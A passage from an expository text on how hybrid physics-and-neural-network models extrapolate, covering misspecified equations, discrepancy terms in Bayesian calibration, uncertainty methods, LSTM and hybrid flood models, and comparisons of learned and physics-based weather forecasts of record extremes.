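A hybrid model relies most on its known equation where it has no data, so a mistake in the equation does most harm there. Suppose the ecologist from the population example forgets about crowding and assumes dx/dt = rx, so that the population grows by the same percentage in every unit of time. The counts start at 1 and reach 10 at t = 2.40, and a growth rate of r = 0.96 takes the curve through both points. Between them, the curve is never more than about 2.5 per cent below the true population. At t = 8, however, it gives about 2,170, while the true value is 97. The network that had no built-in law and continued in a straight line came much closer, at 60.

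The model of the Duffing oscillator failed in the same way when SINDy's list of candidate terms lacked the cubic one, as did the energy-conserving network that Greydanus and colleagues trained on a real pendulum. Both models were acceptable near their data and wrong further away. The ecologist can at least foresee the direction of the error, since anyone who knows that food runs out knows that 2,170 is too high. But that knowledge comes from outside the model, and it isn't enough to work out the size of the error.

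### A wrong form and an undetermined parameter

An equation with the right form can also give a bad forecast. The ecologist could use the correct law, dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), and still be unable to determine the ceiling K because several values fit about equally well. Each row of the table uses the growth rate r that takes the curve through both 1 and 10.

| Ceiling K | Growth rate r | Forecast at t = 3 | At t = 4 | At t = 8 |
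|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.04 | 16.0 | 29 | 49 |
| 100 (the truth) | 1.00 | 16.9 | 36 | 97 |
| None | 0.96 | 17.8 | 47 | 2,170 |

All three curves stay within 3 per cent of the true population up to t = 2.40, so counts accurate only to 3 per cent can't show which ceiling is right. This is an identifiability problem, and more accurate counts would solve it. But the equation dx/dt = rx is misspecified, so more accurate counts would only make its misfit easier to see.

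If the data don't determine K, dropping it from the equation makes the remaining parameter r look very precise, but can also make the equation wrong. In *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025) warn against simplifying a model until the data determine all its parameters, as researchers in biology often do. They simulated cells whose growth slows with the square of the density and fitted the ordinary law, in which growth slows in proportion to density. The fits were excellent, but the estimated growth rate depended on how many cells were in the dish at the start. A researcher comparing two dishes with different starting numbers would have concluded that the cells were of different kinds.

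### Why the error bars are too narrow

Suppose each count is typically off by 3 per cent, and the ecologist estimates r from the first and last counts. Carrying these errors through dx/dt = rx gives a 95 per cent range of about 1,710 to 2,760 for the population at t = 8. With a hundred independent counts at each of the two times, the range shrinks to about 2,120 to 2,220. Both ranges are far above the true value of 97, so the extra counts make the ecologist more confident in a wrong prediction.

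The calculation assumes that dx/dt = rx is true and finds the values of r that agree with the counts. More counts narrow these values around 0.96, the best value for the wrong equation. The calculation doesn't account for the difference between the equation and the real population, so the range includes the variance from the identity given earlier but not the bias, which here is more than 2,000.

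Browning and colleagues show the same effect with an equation that is less obviously wrong. In a common laboratory experiment, researchers scrape a strip of a dish clear and watch the remaining cells multiply and spread into the gap. In the simulated version, growth at every spot followed the ordinary crowding law, with a true growth rate of 1 per day. Browning and colleagues then fitted that law to the average density of the whole dish. Although the law holds at each spot, it is wrong for the average because the cells outside the gap are more crowded than the average suggests. They compared this fit with that of a flexible model, which replaces the law's factor 1 − x/K with an unknown smooth curve. The table gives 95 per cent intervals for the growth rate.

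| Measurements per time point | Crowding law, wide gap | Crowding law, narrow gap | Flexible curve, wide gap | Flexible curve, narrow gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65–0.70 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.77–1.12 | 0.75–1.17 |
| 200 | 0.689–0.697 | 0.909–0.918 | 0.91–1.05 | 0.95–1.11 |

None of the intervals from the crowding law contains the true value, 1, and with more data they narrow around two different wrong values. The flexible model's intervals all contain 1, but they are wider and narrow more slowly, because the arrangement of the cells can't be worked out from average densities, however many are measured.

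In another test, without a gap, the dish started half full. The flexible model left the growth rate of sparse cells uncertain by orders of magnitude, while the misspecified law gave a precise but wrong value. The wide interval is the better answer, because data from a dish that starts half full contain very little information about how sparse cells grow. The ecologist has the opposite problem of predicting a crowded population from counts of a sparse one, and an interval that reflected the uncertainty there would also be very wide.

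### Giving the error its own term

Statisticians have a standard way to put the missing error into the calculation. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), proposed the framework that most later work builds on. In its simplest form it is

observation = simulator(x, θ) + discrepancy(x) + noise.

Here x is the conditions of the experiment and θ is the simulator's unknown parameters. The discrepancy is the difference between the simulator and reality that would remain even without measurement noise.

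Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) studied what the discrepancy term can and can't do, using an example they call the simple machine. *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) gives the results. The machine turns effort x into work. The simulator assumes work = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency without losses and its true value is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction and delivers 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). The table shows the estimates of β, with their standard deviations, from fits that ignore the discrepancy.

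| Range of effort in the data | 11 observations | 91 observations | Unlimited observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 ± 0.023 | 0.528 ± 0.007 | 0.529 |

With 91 observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimate of β is more than six standard deviations from the true value. The best-fitting β also changes with the range of effort, so a value fitted in one range is biased in another. At an effort of 6, the machine delivers 3.0 units of work, but the line fitted to unlimited data between 0.1 and 4 predicts 3.4.

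Using the true β would make this forecast worse. With β = 0.65, the simulator predicts 3.9, because 0.65 is the efficiency of a machine without losses. The fitted value is a wrong estimate of β, but it partly accounts for friction. The true value helps only if the forecaster also knows the discrepancy between the simulator and the machine.

In a second example from the same slides, an object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator has roughly the right shape, and O'Hagan fitted it to 91 observations from the warming phase, up to t = 1. The fitted simulator predicted a peak temperature of 19.4 ± 1.6 at t = 5.0 ± 0.5, but the true peak was 12.2 at t = 2.2. With observations up to t = 2, the predicted peak fell to 14.8 ± 0.4 at t = 3.6 ± 0.1. This second forecast was closer to the truth, but its errors were larger relative to its standard deviations.

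Modellers usually describe the discrepancy with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. Its average is typically zero, so before seeing data the modeller expects errors in either direction. Near observations, the curve follows the gap between simulator and reality. Far from them, it returns to zero with a wide band of uncertainty, and the forecast reverts to the simulator's prediction.

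This partly fixed the problem in the simple machine. The estimate of β became much less certain and no longer converged on a wrong value, though it still missed the true one. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the data, were good and improved with more observations. At an effort of 6, with data only up to 4, more observations didn't help, and the predictions became worse at higher efforts. O'Hagan adds that the prediction intervals outside the data are wide but may not be wide enough.

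The reason is that β and the discrepancy can trade off perfectly. For any β whatsoever, setting

discrepancy(x) = real work − βx

reproduces reality exactly. Unlimited data would therefore reveal the machine's true curve within the range of the data, but neither β nor the curve beyond that range.

Separating the two requires information beyond the data. For the simple machine, a modeller who understands friction can require the discrepancy to be zero at zero effort, to start out flat, and to become more negative as effort rises. O'Hagan expects such a model to do better, but stresses that extrapolation also requires good knowledge of the discrepancy outside the range of the data. Similarly, the ecologist could require the effect of crowding to vanish in a sparse population and strengthen as the population grows. This would rule out a forecast above exponential growth, but it wouldn't determine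 the population's ceiling.

### Can a better method find the true parameters?

Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, try to separate parameters from discrepancy under more general assumptions. They split the discrepancy into a part that remains at the true parameter values, a part proportional to the error in the parameters, and a residual for everything more complicated. They prove that this split makes the parameters identifiable if the first part has a known average over certain ranges of conditions. By default, they take this average to be zero.

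The data can't confirm that assumption. In the simple machine it is false, because friction only reduces the work. If a modeller assumed that the discrepancy averages zero between efforts of 0 and 4, the method would identify β as about 0.57, which is again wrong. Li and Xiong found in simulations that their estimates stayed accurate when the assumed average was wrong. However, all but one of their simulated examples used a simulator with a squared term centred exactly on the true parameter values, which is the structure their residual is designed to detect.

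Li and Xiong also tested the method on industrial data from mirrors used to make computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light. These mirrors consist of many thin layers that mix when heated, which lowers their reflectance, the fraction of light they reflect (between 0 and 1). The simulator describes this process with two unknown constants and omits effects such as roughening and sudden changes as stress is released. Li and Xiong fitted five methods, all with the same simulator and data, to mirrors heated to at most 400 degrees, then predicted the reflectance of mirrors heated to higher temperatures. A good method's 90 per cent intervals should contain about 90 per cent of the new measurements.

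| Treatment of the discrepancy | Typical error in reflectance | New measurements inside the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan's method | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Discrepancy kept separate from the effect of the parameters | 0.023 | 60% |
| Parameters defined as those that fit best | 0.113 | 0% |
| Li and Xiong's method without the residual | 0.028 | 100% |
| Li and Xiong's full method | 0.011 | 100% |

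The 90 per cent intervals therefore contained anywhere from none to all of the measurements, depending on the assumption made about the simulator's error. The methods in the second and third rows also gave stable, concentrated estimates of the two constants, so the failure could not be seen from those estimates. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method left the constants very uncertain, but its intervals were much more trustworthy.

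Li and Xiong take their result as evidence that recovering the true parameters is the key to extrapolation. Nobody knows the true constants of these mirrors, so the test can't show that Li and Xiong recovered them, and the simple machine is a counterexample to the general claim. Their forecasts were clearly the best of the five, but the test covered only one material and one split of the data.

### How a network can hide a wrong equation

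The learned correction term of a hybrid model is also a discrepancy, placed inside the differential equation. It can trade off with the known part, as the pendulum's correction did with w. Loman and Baker (revised 2026), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, give another example. A substance X promotes its own production at an unknown rate A(X) and decays at a rate d:

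dX/dt = A(X) − dX.

Suppose a network learns the function A(X) and the modeller fits the decay rate d. For any other decay rate d*, the network can learn A*(X) = A(X) + (d* − d)X instead. The extra term cancels the change in the decay rate, so even perfect data can't distinguish the two models. In Loman and Baker's simulations, a wide range of decay rates fitted equally well.

A fact about the learned part can break the tie. If production must level off when X is large, then A and A* must both become flat, and this is possible only if d* = d. The correct split still doesn't guarantee a good forecast, as the ecologist can find out by repairing dx/dt = rx with a network:

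dx/dt = 0.96x + NN(x).

With perfect training, the network learns 0.04x − 0.01x², and the hybrid matches the true growth at every population from 1 to 10. Beyond 10, the forecast depends on how the network extrapolates. If its output stays constant, as it eventually does with tanh units, the hybrid predicts about 2,030 at t = 8. If its output continues linearly with its slope at x = 10, the hybrid predicts about 990, the same as the neural ODE with no known part.

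The ecologist could also use the fact that crowding vanishes in a sparse population, which fixes r at its true value of 1. The network then learns −0.01x². If its output stays constant beyond x = 10, the forecast becomes about 2,440, worse than before. APHYNITY's rule of preferring the smallest correction would choose an r of about 0.93. None of these choices supplies the missing information about how crowding grows beyond x = 10.

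Within the range of the data, a network can compensate for a poor equation and make it look good, so a low error there is weak evidence that the equation is right. Hydrologists found in 2024 that a network which adjusts a runoff model's parameters over time can make up for defects in the model's structure.

The same flexibility is useful when the network replaces the doubtful part of an equation and the rest is sound. Loman and Baker simulated an epidemic in which the infection rate wasn't proportional to the number of infected people. A model that assumed proportionality matched the observed infections closely, but it overestimated the total outbreak and gave a narrow interval around a slightly wrong recovery rate. A hybrid that learned the infection rate gave an estimate consistent with the true recovery rate, and its interval was hardly wider than if the correct formula had been known.

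Replacing a formula with a network sometimes makes predictions much less accurate. In a model of an insect population, Loman and Baker replaced the formula for the death rate of larvae with a network and predicted the number of eggs, which they had not measured. The predictions were much worse than with the correct formula. In a model of a chain of four chemicals, the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared once they required the learned function to be decreasing and to stay between two limits. They used the true limits, which a modeller would rarely know.

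### Do uncertainty methods for hybrids give a warning?

One way to estimate a hybrid's uncertainty is to train an ensemble of many copies, each from a different random start, and use the spread of their forecasts as the error bar. Another is Bayesian fitting, which gives every setting of the parameters and weights a probability based on prior beliefs and on how well that setting fits the data. A computer can't calculate this distribution exactly for a network, so modellers approximate it. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws a sequence of settings in which the more probable ones appear more often. Variational inference saves time by replacing the distribution with a simpler one, often a bell curve for each weight.

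Schmid and colleagues compared all three methods on a simulated epidemic. In the equations, people moved from susceptible to exposed, then infected, then recovered, and a network learned how the transmission rate changed over time. The training data were 30 measurements each of the infected and recovered groups, from an epidemic that began with 99.5 per cent of people susceptible. They then used each method to predict an epidemic that began with 80 per cent susceptible and 10 per cent already exposed.

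| Method | Computing time | Good prediction from the new starting state? |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of up to 10,000 copies | 4 to 12 hours on 20 processor cores | No |
| MCMC | 5 to 7 days on 20 cores | Yes |
| Variational inference | Under a day on one core | No |

The error bars from variational inference had already failed to cover the true numbers of unmeasured people in the original epidemic. The ensemble's error bars had covered most of them, but the model copies it kept were all similar, while MCMC found several distinct groups of settings that explained the data. The width of the ensemble's error bars also depended heavily on how well a copy had to fit the data to be kept. MCMC was the best of the three, though Schmid and colleagues report that its chains didn't properly converge.

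This test used a correct equation. The network's only input was time, which covered the same period in both epidemics, so the new starting state entered through the known part of the model. Schmid and colleagues say they assume the model's bias is negligible but can't guarantee it. If the equations had omitted loss of immunity, for example, every ensemble member and every MCMC sample would have omitted it too.

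Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence. Loman and Baker refit a hybrid 100 to 200 times and compare the learned functions. Wide differences among functions that all fit the data show that the data don't determine the function, but the functions may agree only because every refit uses the same network design and training method. If the ecologist's hybrids all used tanh units, for example, each would eventually level off outside the data, and they could agree closely on a forecast of about 2,000.

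Failure to calculate error bars can itself be a sign that a model will extrapolate poorly. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto tried to compute confidence intervals for the 1,362-parameter neural ODE that did poorly from a new starting state. The standard method measures how much the predictions respond to each parameter and inverts the resulting matrix, but this matrix had no inverse because some combinations of parameters had no effect on the fit. A 32-parameter network, which they chose partly for its narrow confidence intervals, had an error of about 4 per cent from the new starting state, compared with 12 and 14 per cent for the large one. They trained the two networks by different methods, so size may not explain the whole difference.

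More varied experiments also helped. In a hybrid version of the same oscillator, Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto took 500 measurements of each state variable from a single run, and the least certain parameter had a confidence interval of 881 per cent. Splitting the same number of measurements between two runs with different starting states cut this to 278 per cent, and removing small and uncertain weights from the network cut it further, to 84 per cent. The second run added new information, but removing weights narrows the interval partly by assuming that those weights are zero. The narrower interval may therefore be as misleading as the ecologist's precise r after dropping the ceiling.

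Giampiccolo, Marchetti and Iacca (2025), in *A novel approach to quantify out-of-distribution uncertainty*, announced a framework for neural ODEs and hybrids that is meant to identify when a model enters conditions its training data did not cover. Such a warning would be useful, but it would not show whether the equation is right. The ecologist's population leaves the range of the counts at t = 2.40 under both the correct law and the wrong one. A method that only measures distance from the data would give the same warning for the forecast of 97 as for a forecast of 2,170 from the same starting point.

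### Checks that can expose a wrong equation

A constant in the equation should keep the same value when the modeller fits it to different parts of the data. If the ecologist fits dx/dt = rx to the growth from 1 to 4 and then to the growth from 4 to 10, r falls from 0.98 to 0.93. With one count at each time and a 3 per cent error in each count, this difference could easily be chance, but with a hundred counts at each of the three times it would be about seven times its standard error. The efficiency of the simple machine and the growth rate of Browning and colleagues' cells also changed between data sets. Browning and colleagues note that data from a single starting density would probably not have revealed the problem.

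A wrong equation can also leave a pattern in the errors of the fit. Noise scatters the counts on both sides of a correct curve, whereas the exponential curve through the first and last counts runs below all the true values in between. This check needs accurate data too, because the curve is at most 2.5 per cent too low.

A modeller learns more by withholding a whole regime than by withholding single points at random. A single count removed at random lies between others, and the exponential law predicts it within 2.5 per cent. If the ecologist instead fits only the growth from 1 to 5 and forecasts the population at t = 2.40, the law gives 10.4 instead of 10. This 4 per cent error arises over only one doubling. By the time the population reaches 97, more than three doublings later, the exponential forecast is too high by a factor of 22. The withheld regime should therefore be about as far from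 the training data as the intended use, if such data exist. Li and Xiong's split by temperature was a test of this kind, and two methods whose parameter estimates had looked reliable failed it.

When no distant data exist, comparing rival equations can show how much a forecast depends on the choice of equation. The three population curves differ by about 11 per cent at t = 3, so the ecologist can give a forecast for that time with some confidence. At t = 8 they range from 49 to 2,170, which is too wide to justify any single number. The comparison also shows which measurement would be most useful next. At t = 4 the curves predict 29, 36 and 47, so one count with a 3 per cent error would tell them apart. But even close agreement between the curves doesn't rule out a shared mistake. For example, all three would miss an epidemic that killed half the population.

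In a hybrid, the modeller needs to check the correction term's trend inside the data as well as its size during a forecast. The ecologist's correction is close to zero at a population of 4, about 3 per cent of the known part at 7 and 6 per cent at 10. The true correction would keep growing and would cancel the known part at a population of 100. But if the network's output stays constant during a forecast, the correction's share shrinks towards zero as the population grows, which could falsely reassure the modeller.

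The ecologist can even use the trend to find what the equation lacks. Dividing the learned correction by x and plotting the result against x gives a straight line, 0.04 − 0.01x. Adding this line to the assumed growth rate of 0.96 gives a growth rate per head of 1 − 0.01x, which reaches zero at a population of 100. The ecologist can then add the missing term to the equation, where it will keep growing with the population, and test the new equation on the next counts.

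## Do physical equations help predict floods and weather beyond the historical record?

Hydrologists have decades of daily measurements, so they can train a model only on years without large floods and then test it on years with them. Weather researchers can run a similar test because thousands of places break a local record every year. Researchers in both fields have compared learned models with models built on physical equations, and some of their conclusions conflict.

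### Three ways to model a river

A conceptual river model treats a basin, the land that drains to one point on a river, as a few stores of water. Rain fills the stores, and they empty into one another, into the air and into the river. In the simplest version, a store holding an amount S of water follows

dS/dt = rain − evaporation − kS,

where kS is the flow out of the store. Hydrologists express all these amounts as depths of water spread over the basin. If k is 0.2 per day, a store with 50 millimetres of water releases 10 millimetres a day. A storm that adds 100 millimetres raises the release to 30 millimetres a day, and one that adds 200 raises it to 50. The outflow has no upper limit, because rain that doesn't evaporate has to leave the store eventually.

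A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network that takes in a year of weather day by day and updates a list of internal numbers, the cell states. Each day, an input gate controls how much new information enters each cell state, and a forget gate controls how much of the old value remains. The last step turns the cell states into a river flow. An LSTM has no water stores and doesn't have to conserve water.

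In the hybrid model, the LSTM supplies 210 parameters to 16 copies of a conceptual model called HBV. The hybrid averages the copies' outflows and spreads the result over time to produce the flow forecast. Some of the parameters can change from day to day, but the water still has to pass through HBV's stores.

### Training without the large floods

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation*, compared an LSTM, the hybrid model and HBV alone on 531 river basins in the United States. For each basin they estimated the five-year flood, a flow that the river exceeds in about one year out of five. They trained the models on years when the flow stayed below this level and tested them on 3,429 years when it rose above it.

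They first scored the models on every day of the test years, with a form of R² where 1 is a perfect forecast. The median score was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV alone. They fitted HBV to each basin separately but trained the other two models on all the basins together.

Most days in a flood year are ordinary, so the researchers also scored 17,580 individual peaks. The LSTM had slightly lower errors on peaks up to the size of a 25-year flood. On rarer floods, the LSTM and the hybrid were about equal, differing by less than training runs that varied only in their random start. The typical error on floods rarer than the 50-year flood was close to 60 per cent, so none of the models predicted them well. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found no strong evidence that either the LSTM or the hybrid extrapolates better overall, though the hybrid had slightly lower errors and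 produced higher peaks in the most extreme cases.

The LSTM and the hybrid performed similarly on average but differed in two regions. In the dry basins of the central United States, the LSTM tended to do better. Heavy rain there can run straight off the surface, but HBV sends all water through stores that release it gradually, and the hybrid has the same flaw. In the Pacific Northwest, the hybrid did better on floods rarer than the 100-year flood, because many of these floods exceeded the largest flow the LSTM could output.

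### Why an LSTM's forecast levels off

An LSTM of this kind computes the flow, apart from a fixed rescaling, as

flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ, with h = (output gate) × tanh(cell state).

The output gate lies between 0 and 1 and the tanh between −1 and 1, so each h also lies between −1 and 1. The predicted flow therefore cannot exceed b plus the sum of the absolute values of the weights w, whatever the weather. This ceiling is fixed once training has set b and w. In the American test the ceiling was 83.9 millimetres a day, and the highest flow the LSTM predicted was 78.9. Of the ten Pacific Northwest basins with the largest errors, seven had floods above the ceiling.

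This failure is easier to foresee than most failures of black-box networks, because anyone with the trained weights can calculate the ceiling before making a forecast. The network will underestimate any flood above that ceiling. The ceiling was low partly because the researchers had removed the large floods from the training data, which nobody would do in practice.

The hybrid has no such ceiling, but it also underestimated the largest floods, again partly because HBV lacks a fast route for surface water. The LSTM could partly compensate by changing a parameter that controls how quickly rain moves between the stores, but in violent storms this parameter reached its limit. The rainfall data may also have been too low. In two Oregon basins, more water flowed out during a flood than had fallen as rain, and a model that conserves water can't reproduce this. Alternatively, the extra water may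 have been melting snow, in which case HBV's snow equation is at fault. An LSTM on its own can learn to correct for rain gauges that consistently read too low, so requiring a model to conserve water can be a disadvantage when the rainfall data are wrong.

### Storms larger than any on record

In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM and the same kind of hybrid on 196 Swiss basins without removing any floods. In 25 of the basins, they then replaced the measured rain on 201 very wet dates from the test period with the storms that engineers plan for, those expected at a given place once in 50, 100 or 300 years.

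In the three cases with the most runoff, the 300-year storm brought 39 per cent more rain in a day than the 50-year storm. The hybrid's predicted peak flow rose by 51 per cent and the LSTM's by 6 per cent. Hydrologists expect flow to grow faster than rain because more of the ground becomes saturated, so the LSTM's response is physically implausible. Even with 1,000 millimetres of rain a day for several days, the LSTM never predicted more than 60 millimetres of flow a day, although its training data included a flood of 183 millimetres a day.

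The calculated ceiling was 73 millimetres a day, so the tanh in the last step doesn't fully explain the limit of 60. Baste and colleagues found that in most of the one-day storms the input gate kept the extra rain out of the cell states, or the forget gate discarded most of what the network had stored. Larger networks and more data helped only partly, as the table (in millimetres a day) shows.

| LSTM | Calculated ceiling | Highest flow reached | Largest flood in training |
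|---|---|---|---|
| 64 cell states, Swiss basins | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 cell states, Swiss basins | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 cell states, Swiss and American basins | 194 | 110 | 299 |

All three networks failed to predict flows as high as some in their own training data, so extrapolation isn't the whole problem. Baste and colleagues suspect the training method, because very large floods are so rare that fitting them hardly lowers the average error.

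These storms were invented, so there are no measured floods to check the models' accuracy against, and the experiment shows only which model responds more plausibly. On the real weather of the same 201 dates, the LSTM was more accurate, with a typical error of 1.08 millimetres a day against 1.22 for the hybrid. The hybrid's highest predicted flow, 144 millimetres a day, was also below the largest flood in the training data.

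Earlier studies summarised by Baste and colleagues also reached conflicting results. Frame and colleagues (2022) found that an LSTM predicted the most extreme American floods better than one conceptual model and slightly worse than another. They also tested an LSTM that conserves mass, and Baste and colleagues concluded from the results that conservation alone is not enough. Using a slightly different test, Song and colleagues (2024) found that a hybrid model outperformed an LSTM.

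### Record-breaking weather

Weather services forecast by solving the equations of atmospheric motion on a global grid. The best-known learned weather models contain none of these equations. They learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with an older version of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) physics model. Physics models therefore influence their training data and usually also supply the atmospheric state from which their forecasts start.

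*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast. It counts a value as a record if it falls outside the ERA5 range for that grid cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, many of them from neighbouring cells in the same heatwave or storm.

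Most of the learned models were more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES had lower errors on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts fell further short when a record was broken by a wider margin. HRES showed this pattern much less. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data, while physical principles allow HRES to go beyond it.

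The LSTM's cap follows from the network's formula, but Zhang and colleagues inferred the weather models' cap from the pattern of errors. Several later papers argue that this pattern has another explanation.

### A forecast of the mean and a single simulation

The three learned models in this comparison each predict a single value for each place and time. Each is trained to minimize either the average squared error, for which the best forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes, or the average absolute error, for which it is the median. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather.

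Suppose that on many similar mornings, the afternoon temperature is equally likely to be 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42 degrees, and nothing known in the morning can narrow this down. The local record is 39. The mean and the median are both 38, so a perfect forecast of either is 38 every day. It never predicts a record, although the temperature exceeds 39 on two days in five. On those days it averages 41, so the forecast is 3 degrees too low on average. On days that reach 42, the forecast is 4 degrees too low. The further the temperature exceeds the record, the larger the error, even though nothing limits how high the forecast can go.

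Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove the general result for the mean in *Beyond the record*. A mean forecast averages over high and low outcomes, and selecting the days that turned out extreme discards the low ones. The forecast is therefore too low on average on those days, and raising the threshold either increases the shortfall or leaves it unchanged. The same is true of a median forecast whenever the record lies above it. The growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found therefore don't by themselves show that the models can't extrapolate.

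A single simulation can predict a record. If it produces each of the five temperatures equally often, it exceeds 39 on two days in five, as the weather does, but not necessarily on the same days. The table compares it with the mean forecast and with a third forecast that adds 3 degrees to the mean every day.

| Forecast | Average error, all days | Average error, record days | Typical error, record days | Days with a record forecast |
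|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mean | 0 | −3 | 3.2 | None |
| A single simulation | 0 | −3 | 4.2 | 40% |
| The mean plus 3 degrees | +3 | 0 | 1.0 | All |

The third forecast predicts a record every day, so it is useless as a warning, but it is by far the best on days when a record is set. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because testing forecasts only on days when something extreme happened favors those that overpredict extremes.

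The example also shows that the difference between means and simulations doesn't fully explain the success of HRES. Given the same information, a perfect single simulation has a larger typical error on record days than a perfect mean. If HRES has a smaller error on those days, then either it exaggerates, has information the learned models lack, or benefits from how the errors are measured, or the learned models fall short of a perfect mean.

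### Misses, false alarms and the choice of truth

Exaggeration explains part of the result for heat. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three learned models on the records of 2022. Its authors include the lead author of the disputed study. The table gives the heat results for forecasts of one to ten days.

| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
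|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest records but gave many false alarms. It generally came first when only the observed records were scored, and last at longer forecast lengths on a score that also counts false alarms. But that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. When Biegert and colleagues separated the information in the forecasts from their tendency to run too high or too low, the four models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes. A city that would rather open cooling centres needlessly than miss a deadly heatwave may still prefer HRES as it stands, or it could lower the temperature at which a learned forecast triggers a warning.

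An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), tried to remove this tendency before comparing the models. It turned each single forecast into a set of probabilities, using the best possible conversion for each model. After this step the learned models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, gave the more informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including records. The researchers fitted the conversion to the same data they used for scoring, so the result shows what the forecasts could achieve, not what a weather service would have achieved with them.

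Rankings also depend on what counts as the true temperature. Instruments don't measure every grid cell, so researchers use either ERA5 or the operational analysis, which is ECMWF's best estimate of the current weather and the starting point for HRES forecasts. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring each model against its own reference. Van Velthoven and colleagues selected the records of 2020 with ERA5 and scored the same two-day forecasts against both references. The errors are in degrees for heat and metres per second for wind.

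| Reference for measuring errors | HRES, heat | GraphCast, heat | HRES, wind | GraphCast, wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| Operational analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For heat, changing only the reference changes which model has the lower error. For wind, HRES has the lower error with either reference, even when the operational analysis is also used to select the records. Exaggerated forecasts don't easily explain this advantage, since in the 2022 comparison HRES forecast almost exactly as many wind records as occurred. The learned models' wind forecasts may be smoother than even a perfect mean forecast, or HRES may benefit from its finer grid. Of the findings of Zhang and colleagues, HRES's advantage on observed wind records has held up best.

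### Comparing probabilities with probabilities

Weather services usually run an ensemble, a set of simulations that start from slightly different states, and use the share that predict an event as its probability. Newer learned models also produce ensembles, so researchers can compare them with physical models without comparing an average forecast to a single simulation.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with those from ECMWF's physics ensemble. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A 30 per cent forecast of a record scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't, so the score penalises both misses and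 false alarms. For record heat forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24 per cent better than the physics ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21 per cent better.

The physics ensemble also missed more records completely. Depending on the forecast length, 39 to 45 per cent of the records were hotter than all 50 of its members, compared with 9 to 21 per cent for the learned ensembles.

Much of this gap comes from an easily corrected fault in the physics ensemble. Its members were too similar to one another, and the observed temperature was above all of them far more often than below. Wessel and colleagues fitted a simple statistical correction to the forecasts of 2018 and 2019 that adjusts the ensemble's average and widens its spread. After this correction, only 9 to 16 per cent of the records were above every member, about the same as for the learned systems. But the corrected ensemble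 predicted too many records, and its Brier score improved by only 14 per cent. The physics equations could produce temperatures beyond the record, and the remaining difference was in how well the systems assigned probabilities.

The choice of reference data matters here too. These results use the operational analysis, on which both learned systems had trained. It contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which are a more independent check, the learned systems again scored better, but by smaller margins of 7 and 10 per cent at three days. About half the station records were still hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics ensemble.

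Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles further beyond the record, using ERA5 as the reference. For heat two days ahead, the learned systems did 18 to 34 per cent better at the old record on a score for the size and probability of exceedances. Their advantage grew to between 55 and 62 per cent at two standard deviations beyond the record, where the standard deviation measures how much the month's hottest value varies from year to year. These results would be difficult to reconcile with a hard cap on learned forecasts at the old record.

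However, only 28 cases in the year went that far, and some may belong to the same heatwave. The physics ensemble predicted such extremes about eight times too often, so the learned systems gained mostly by raising fewer false alarms. When these extremes did occur, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18 per cent worse than those of the physics ensemble. For cold, all four learned systems did better than the physics ensemble even on the extremes that occurred. For wind, one learned system stayed ahead of the physics ensemble throughout, two lost their lead on the most extreme records in longer-range forecasts, and a small version of GenCast did worse throughout.

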